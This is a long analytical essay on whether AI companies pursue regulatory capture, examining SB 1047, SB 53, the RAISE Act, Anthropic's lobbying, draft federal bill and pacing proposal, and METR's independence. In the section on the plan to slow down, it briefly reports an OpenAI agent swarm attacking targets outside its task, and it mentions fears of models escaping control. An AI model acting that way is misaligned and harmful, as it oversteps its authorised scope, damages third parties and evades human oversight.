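| OpenAI | Support | Opposed |
| Google | Support | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Support, with requests for stricter rules | Requested weaker rules, then gave qualified support |
| xAI | Support, though as a newcomer it might fear the costs | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill |
| Meta | Oppose | Opposed |
| Investors in startups | Oppose | Mostly opposed |

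OpenAI and Google provide the most useful evidence, because the two explanations predict opposite behaviour from them. OpenAI (2024) marked its letter to Wiener "OPPOSE" and said it preferred federal regulation. Google and Meta also sent critical letters, according to ThePrint. At a public meeting, Wiener rejected the accusation that large technology companies had drafted his bill, saying they had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly" (Transformer, *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*). He mentioned the opposition of TechNet, a technology trade association. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, also opposed the bill.

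Suppose a lab that sells closed models would publicly oppose 20 per cent of the bills that help it and 80 per cent of the bills that hurt it. Someone who first thought SB 1047 equally likely to help or hurt OpenAI should see an 80 per cent chance that the bill would hurt it after learning that OpenAI opposed it. Google's opposition should raise that figure, but by less than if it were independent of OpenAI's, since the two companies faced the same politics and belonged to some of the same lobbying groups. The percentages are invented, but realistic ones would probably also make OpenAI's opposition evidence that the bill would hurt it.

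The labs' public opposition to SB 1047 makes it unlikely that they secretly wanted the bill, though a determined sceptic might suspect it because Yandle's bootleggers stay out of sight. The opposition gave Newsom reasons for a veto that many people already expected, so a company that wanted the law would have been wiser to say nothing.

Musk's support is harder to interpret. He had called for AI regulation for years, and xAI was spending enough on computing to expect the bill to cover it. He was also a bitter rival of OpenAI and may have liked a law that put pressure on it. Since xAI was then behind the leaders, his support is somewhat better evidence for the bill than the market leader's support would have been.

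Anthropic's demands are more informative than its final position. In July it proposed that the state should hold companies responsible after they cause a catastrophe, instead of enforcing rules beforehand. Lovely reports that it got most of this. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen's list of the main requests that Wiener refused: weaker protection for whistleblowers, optional audits, and no duty on cloud companies to check their customers. None of these would have kept a competitor out, and most would have made compliance cheaper for every company the law covered, which is consistent with an attempt to weaken the law. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

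### Can a law entrench companies that oppose it?

Accelerationists can fairly reply that a company can dislike a law and still come out of it stronger. When Europe's privacy law took effect, websites dropped smaller competitors of Google and Facebook, whether or not those two companies had wanted the law. The labs' positions on SB 1047 are therefore stronger evidence of what they wanted and expected than of what the bill would have done. OpenAI might also have opposed a state law because it hoped for a federal one that suited it better. In that case, its letter would not rule out that it was seeking capture in Washington, but SB 1047 would still be a poor example of capture.

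This reply drops the claim about the companies' motives but still holds that the law would have entrenched them. A company that expects to lose from a law can be wrong, but it has studied its own costs more closely than most outsiders have. Anyone trying to show that SB 1047 would have entrenched the companies fighting it would have to explain what those companies had missed. The best candidate is the possible withdrawal of open models, but that would have hurt Meta, one of the largest companies in the fight.

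The bill could also have favoured some incumbents over others. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its safety plan was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. Anthropic had asked for a similar rule, under which developers would share liability for a catastrophe if their plans fell short of best practices and this contributed to it. Labs with elaborate safety programmes would help set the standard, while those with thin programmes would have to catch up or accept more legal risk. Wiener defended the bill as turning the large labs' promises into law, which supports the suspicion that it suited companies already doing the safety work.

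That is a plausible advantage for Anthropic over Meta or xAI. But it is an advantage only over other rich companies, and the less careful ones could remove it by spending more on safety, which was the point of the bill. Musk also backed the bill, even though xAI's safety plans would have compared poorly with its competitors'.

Auditors might also have profited, since the bill would have required AI developers to hire them. Opponents looked for people who stood to profit in this way among the bill's sponsors, which were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up about $20 million of shares in an AI company after critics called his stake a conflict of interest.

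### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate then approved the final version. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and so put strict duties on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

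Newsom's first complaint is close to the opposite of the startup argument. He vetoed the bill partly because it didn't reach small developers, whereas opponents had warned for months that it would. Covering small models to satisfy him would have made the law much more likely to shut out newcomers. His second complaint is closer to Ng's view that governments should regulate uses, which works better for medical or hiring software than for someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener summarized the veto message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

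The veto may itself have been a case of capture, of the kind that weakens regulation. Industry had a motive to stop the bill and lobbied hard against it. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The most senior of them, Zoe Lofgren, had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, Lovely reports, and her daughter works on Google's legal team. Newsom later announced that Li would lead a group to propose new safeguards. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors, and Li's op-ed against the bill mentioned neither the company nor the investor.

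By Carpenter and Moss's test, this falls short in the same way as most accusations against the bill's supporters. It shows interest and effort, but not that the lobbying changed Newsom's mind, and reasonable people disagreed about whether the bill was good for the public. Li may simply have believed what she wrote. The episode does fit Stigler's account of how a concentrated interest beats a larger and less attentive public. Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had helped to write. The legislature could have overridden the veto, but it had not overridden one since 1979. However, Stigler described industries that acquired regulation, and most of the industry in this case was fighting it off.

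### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom's expert group recommended in June 2025 that California concentrate on transparency, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to do so. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces the $100 million training cost with a test of company size. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers that cross the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents. SB 53 does not forbid developers from releasing a dangerous model, and it does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

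New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it on the model of SB 53. The agreed version uses SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's law in some respects, since developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

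The companies were much friendlier to these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not openly oppose the bill as it had SB 1047 in 2024, but asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead. Meta called the signed law a positive step. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the New York law. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, granted that SB 53 made some allowance for startups but warned that it could squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies.

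The leading labs' support rose as Wiener and his counterparts in New York reduced the liability and removed the ban on risky releases. If the labs had wanted a barrier to competitors, those changes should have lowered their support. The rise is what one would expect from companies that prefer weak rules, or that accept light ones to avoid something worse. It also fits a more innocent explanation, that the later laws were better drafted and required things the companies were already doing.

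Basing the threshold for heavier duties on revenue instead of training cost helps challengers more than anything in SB 1047 did. A lab with $2 billion from investors and no product would have come under the 2024 bill as soon as it trained a $100 million model. Under the newer laws, it avoids the heavier duties until its sales pass $500 million. The change is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a model can help someone attack a power grid whether or not its developer has customers.

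There is no good evidence yet that either law has hurt smaller developers. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A large direct effect is unlikely because most startups never reach 10²⁶ operations and so have no duties under either law. Any harm should appear first among companies approaching $500 million in revenue, but it would be hard to tell whether the laws or something else had led such a company to grow slowly or sell itself.

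## Is Anthropic's campaign for regulation an attempt at capture?

Anthropic has argued for regulation more than any other leading AI developer, so the accelerationist objection should be true of Anthropic if it is true of anyone. Accelerationists think the company wants rules that shut out competitors, but since October 2026 many safety advocates have accused it of the opposite, wanting rules too weak to restrain Anthropic itself.

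### Sacks's first accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who headed its policy work, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". 404 Media quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, answered on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

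Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the accusation a week later. In a statement quoted by Crypto News Navigator, he wrote that Anthropic and the administration both wanted AI to benefit Americans and wanted the United States to keep its lead. Nolan (2025) noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. These statements of agreement don't answer the charge, because a company seeking capture would also want good relations with the government.

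California's SB 53, which Anthropic had just backed, is a better answer. It spares startups the heavier duties, and Anthropic praised those exemptions, so the law was a poor way to hold startups back. But it did suit Anthropic, which said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A rule that requires almost no change from its supporter and binds less careful rivals may still be a good rule. Yandle would also have expected it to attract bootleggers, his term for those who support a regulation because they profit from it.

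### Open models and Chinese competition

By July 2026 Sacks had left that post and was helping to lead the president's council of science advisers, and his complaint had become more specific. Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of systematically prompting Anthropic's models to extract information for building rival products. On the All-In Podcast, Sacks argued that labelling Chinese open-weight models as tainted by theft would scare American developers away from them. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) relays his view that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Sacks named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. They could run it on their own machines without sending any data to China.

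This accusation is more plausible than the first. Anthropic sells closed models, so it could gain far more from restrictions on open-weight models than from burdens on small startups. That same month, Anthropic did not join an open letter defending open-weight models. Its absence isn't much evidence either way, because a company would stay off such a letter whether it feared cheap competitors or worried about dangerous models that nobody could withdraw after release.

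The grounds for any restriction would be more revealing. If Anthropic asked for limits on models that could help someone build a biological weapon, safety could explain the request. A restriction based on stolen technology would apply to harmless models as much as dangerous ones, so its main justification would be commercial or national interest. Anthropic may be right about the theft, which Sacks called unproven, and companies are entitled to complain when rivals copy them. But the company's warnings about catastrophe shouldn't make that complaint more persuasive.

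### The plan to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

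His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of third-party evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
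2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let evaluators confirm it. Amodei also wrote that coordination would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Accelerationists can quote that phrase to support their charge of capture, though companies would not join a plan that ruined them.

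### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly could easily break it. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate, or at least enable, talks between companies. Sacks replied within days that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause.

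Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down alone, but he doesn't address what it would lose by doing so. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of a rival, which is roughly the lead that the columnist Erick Erickson gives the best closed models over open ones in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). If slowing down halves a developer's speed, the lead changes as follows.

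| Who slows down | What happens to a four-month lead |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | It stays at four months |
| Only the leader | The rival catches up after eight months |
| The leader and the rival | It grows to eight months |

The lead doubles in the last case because the rival has the same distance to cover at half the speed. Both sides are therefore partly right. A leader that slows down alone gives up its lead, so even one that cares only about safety has a good reason to seek an agreement. But an agreement that also binds everyone behind it would give it more time to sell the best model on the market. The leader wouldn't necessarily make more money, because its own next model would also take longer, but its rivals would have reason to object.

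The effect on competition therefore depends on who has to slow down. If a limit applies only to the most advanced models, Meta, startups and open-weight developers can keep working at full speed until they reach the frontier, and the leaders' advantage shrinks. A limit on every large training run protects the leaders instead. Amodei's first essay proposed limits for "frontier AI companies", which could mean either kind of limit.

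The legal risk was real. Before the end of September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. The alleged victims are paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about antitrust law and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Executives can announce similar plans without agreeing to anything, so the statements don't prove a cartel. But the suit makes it harder to dismiss Amodei's request for legal cover as a pretext.

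Erickson thinks the essay reveals Anthropic's motive by not mentioning liability. He argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup can't, whereas liability grows with the damage a product does. He is right about the audit if the rule has no exemption for small developers. But in 2024 Anthropic asked California to hold companies liable after a catastrophe instead of enforcing rules beforehand, which weakens his case. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a startup worth $100 million has nothing more to lose once the damage passes $100 million.

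### How independent is METR?

Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an example of an embedded evaluator. Sacks told Anthropic to stop "pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Other evaluators have faced similar attacks over their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

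METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some staff from the labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The financial ties are less direct than Sacks implies. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation,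 a research institute, also gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects Coefficient meant the money for METR, but admits he can't prove it. METR has other backers, including the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED, whose support it announced in October 2024.

Erickson claims more broadly that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding its regulation. He gets one detail wrong when he writes that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn led the round and that Moskovitz was one of several other investors. The overlap does exist, since both men fund AI safety groups and bought shares in Anthropic. But they were funding AI safety work years before the company was founded, so it is unlikely that they took up the cause to protect their shares.

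METR's published work is better evidence of how it treats Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were still far from automating AI research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it fully. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have mentioned the miscounted answer. But METR's independence matters most when it has to tell friends that they can't release a profitable model, which is harder than criticising a survey.

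Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so the company wants evaluators to see it in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition and, apart from its free use of models, most of the second. Its operational independence is less clear because Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic can also require METR to redact some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. The METR team is also small, with six people for a company that employs thousands.

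Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture directly but concedes that money from a common pool or the government would be better.

Even a fully independent evaluator would struggle to verify that an AI system is safe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported similar doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

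If METR is too close to Anthropic, what follows depends on whom it evaluates. A friendly evaluator inside Anthropic would make oversight of Anthropic too weak. Only if the government also gave METR power over Anthropic's competitors would those ties help to keep rivals out, and METR has no such power. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's fiercest rivals, chose METR as one of its own four outside assessors in November, which it would hardly have done if it expected METR to favour Anthropic. (OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.)

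### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's company, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

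The accord is voluntary, so it keeps no company out of the market. Meta joined too, although Erickson had named it as the competitor with most to lose from Anthropic's plans. The accord could become a barrier if the government made it compulsory, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering binding rules. Until then, the risk is that promises the companies enforce themselves will take the place of a law.

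### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is the best evidence so far of what the company wants, since Yandle's bootleggers, the groups that profit from a rule, care about its details. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with support from both parties.

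Both bills would require third-party evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft set no licensing requirements or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and sees this as one of the draft's main weaknesses.

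Anthropic's own policy framework had been stricter in June. According to The Decoder, it called for each large developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Anthropic therefore knew about the problem Bullock described and had already published a remedy.

Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public.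 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing in the draft required the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic later compared this procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that workplace-safety officials can get a temporary court order without notice, even though they deal with ordinary dangers. He thinks officials should be able to withdraw an AI model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He adds that the evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator would then leave Commerce with little evidence to show the judge.

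The Commerce Department could seek an order only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack likely to cost hospitals $900 million and seriously injure 40 people would not qualify. The figures match existing California law, but SB 1047 had set a lower threshold of $500 million for cyberattacks.

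Anthropic's draft would preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws. Anthropic's draft goes further and stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gives the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards later, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible from a company whose co-founder thinks AI could be fully improving itself within a year.

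Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. The draft would also have created federal duties where none existed, a modest gain partly offset by the loss of state laws. But it was weaker overall than a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

A company trying to shut out startups would have written a different proposal. Startups can easily hire cheap, self-certified evaluators, and officials can't easily favour familiar companies if they must persuade a court before blocking a release. The changes from the FRONTIER Act mostly reduce the burden on the developers that the rules cover, and Anthropic is one of the largest of these.

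### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like passed. He said the company had copied the harm figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a real standard, but not one so high that officials never use the power. He noted that the draft kept developers' liability under state common law. He also promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which he called "not precise enough", to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

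His point about abuse deserves weight. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the government had forced Anthropic's two best models off the market in June, and that the company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply-chain risk. After that, even someone with no stake in Anthropic might want a judge involved. But Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls, which officials had used against the company. And fear of officials doesn't explain the clause on evaluators very well. The power to revoke an evaluator's licence would give officials some leverage over a developer, but much less than the power to withdraw its models.

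In November, Amodei outlined a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would make developers assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace progress at the frontier and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Cimino had explained in October that the pacing ideas were too new to put into the draft bill. In December, Amodei said he had not read the draft. If so, the gap between his essays and the bill doesn't necessarily mean he was deceiving anyone, since his lobbyists may have written what they thought Congress would pass. But legislators act on the bill, and the gap makes his essays a poor guide to what Anthropic asks them for in private.

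Anthropic's private requests matter because the company has influence. Sources quoted in Gold's (2026) *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* said that a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic later put an agreement on the bill on hold. A company that can delay a bill has unusual power, whether it wants stricter or looser rules.

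On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed another kind of limit. They wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

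Under a fixed limit, unlike a speed limit, the leader has to stop first while everyone else catches up. A fixed limit would protect incumbents only if they could prove more easily than newcomers that their safeguards were adequate, which could happen if the incumbents wrote the test.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. The objection is technically sound, but a leading company that disliked the limit would also have reason to make it. Publishing the figures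 counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because competitors and regulators can hold the company to them.

### Which explanation fits the record?

If Anthropic were seeking regulation to entrench its position, it should favour low thresholds, official approval that suits experienced applicants, and restrictions on open-weight models. Its complaints about Chinese competitors fit that account, as would a slowdown that bound every company behind it. Most of the other evidence doesn't fit. Anthropic praised SB 53's exemptions for startups, and its draft bill required no licences, even for evaluators. It also let evaluators into its own offices before any law made its rivals do the same. There is therefore little support for the charge that it wants to crush startups, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it wants protection from open models.

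A company pursuing weakening capture would endorse regulation in general but try to soften its details. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 fit this well, and the October draft fits it better, because it would override state laws, leave evaluators unlicensed and require officials to persuade a court before they could block a model. Anthropic's public warnings are harder to explain this way. The White House preferred cooperation to regulation and Congress had passed nothing, so a company that wanted weak rules could have kept quiet. Instead, Anthropic's chief executive told the public that AI might soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which makes strict laws more likely. A cynic can answer that stronger state laws were coming anyway and that a mild federal law would have stopped them. That would explain the draft, but not the September essay or the speed limits that Amodei proposed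 in November.

The remaining explanation is that Anthropic's leaders are sincerely worried and also run a business. This accounts for both the alarming essays and the self-protective bill, but it could account for almost anything. Amodei makes this problem worse by arguing that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, and that this works better when it is in the lead. Someone who believes that can defend nearly any profitable decision as good for safety. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* had already argued that his earlier plan, transparency first and binding rules later, was too slow for the dangers he described. In June, Amodei said that earlier measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible".

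This explanation is only meaningful if some behavior would count against it. For example, sincerely worried people shouldn't give up a safeguard that their own plan depends on just to save a little money or trouble. The clause on evaluators comes close to that, because Amodei's whole plan relies on outsiders who can verify what companies do. It is the part of the record that fits sincere concern worst, unless he really hadn't read it.

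The evidence fits mixed motives and a tendency to soften rules in the details better than it fits a plan to exclude competitors. Neither form of capture meets Carpenter and Moss's test so far, because Anthropic's draft has not become law and policy has not moved towards it. The company's next draft should be more informative. Cimino has promised changes to preemption, which critics had already made hard to defend. If Anthropic also accepted licensed evaluators whom it could neither choose nor pay directly, while keeping small developers exempt, it would take on a real burden without gaining protection from startups.

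## What evidence is there that AI companies have bent the rules in their favour?

The fights over licensing, SB 1047 and Anthropic's draft bill are well known because they were already controversial, so they may not show how AI companies usually behave. Researchers have looked for wider patterns by interviewing policy experts, classifying news reports and analysing companies' submissions to regulators. Public records also show what companies spend on lobbying and elections. Most of this evidence shows companies trying to weaken or block rules. There is much less evidence that they succeeded, and hardly any that a company secured rules that hold back its competitors.

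### What policy experts have seen

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts were mostly American and included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. The team approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

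| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose America its AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university labs that can't afford their own computing |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
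| Status | 7 | Suggesting that only people who build AI understand it |

Influence over the media also came up in seven interviews. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were an important channel at the time.

Most of the experts feared that capture would weaken regulation or prevent it entirely. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that AI developers had no reason yet to build regulatory barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applies. The other said that barriers to entry don't matter much when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument for frontier models.

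A former congressional staffer gave a more believable account of how regulatory capture could entrench large companies. These companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to pay to meet the same standard. Critics suspected Anthropic of something similar when it backed SB 53.

Wei and colleagues found that most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. In Europe, however, the experts described companies trying to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold for its stricter duties. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Mistral was a newcomer trying to soften the law, and the leading companies were asking for much the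 same thing.

The interviews are useful because so much lobbying happens in private, but they record experts' impressions. The fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that experts readily think of it, especially after seeing it in a table, but not that it works better than a donation. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 and before AI companies began spending heavily on elections.

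### Counting capture in the news

A larger study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over the market, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The arguments that companies and officials made in these articles point towards capture that weakens regulation. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Some mechanisms on the list could entrench a company, such as using a dominant position to dictate industry standards, but none of these was among the ten most common.

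The total of 249 is hard to interpret because the frequency of a mechanism depends heavily on which articles someone chooses to read. The researchers collected 25 of the articles because they concerned capture or regulation, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second.

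The articles were also hard to classify. Two researchers read each article separately, and they picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled these differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

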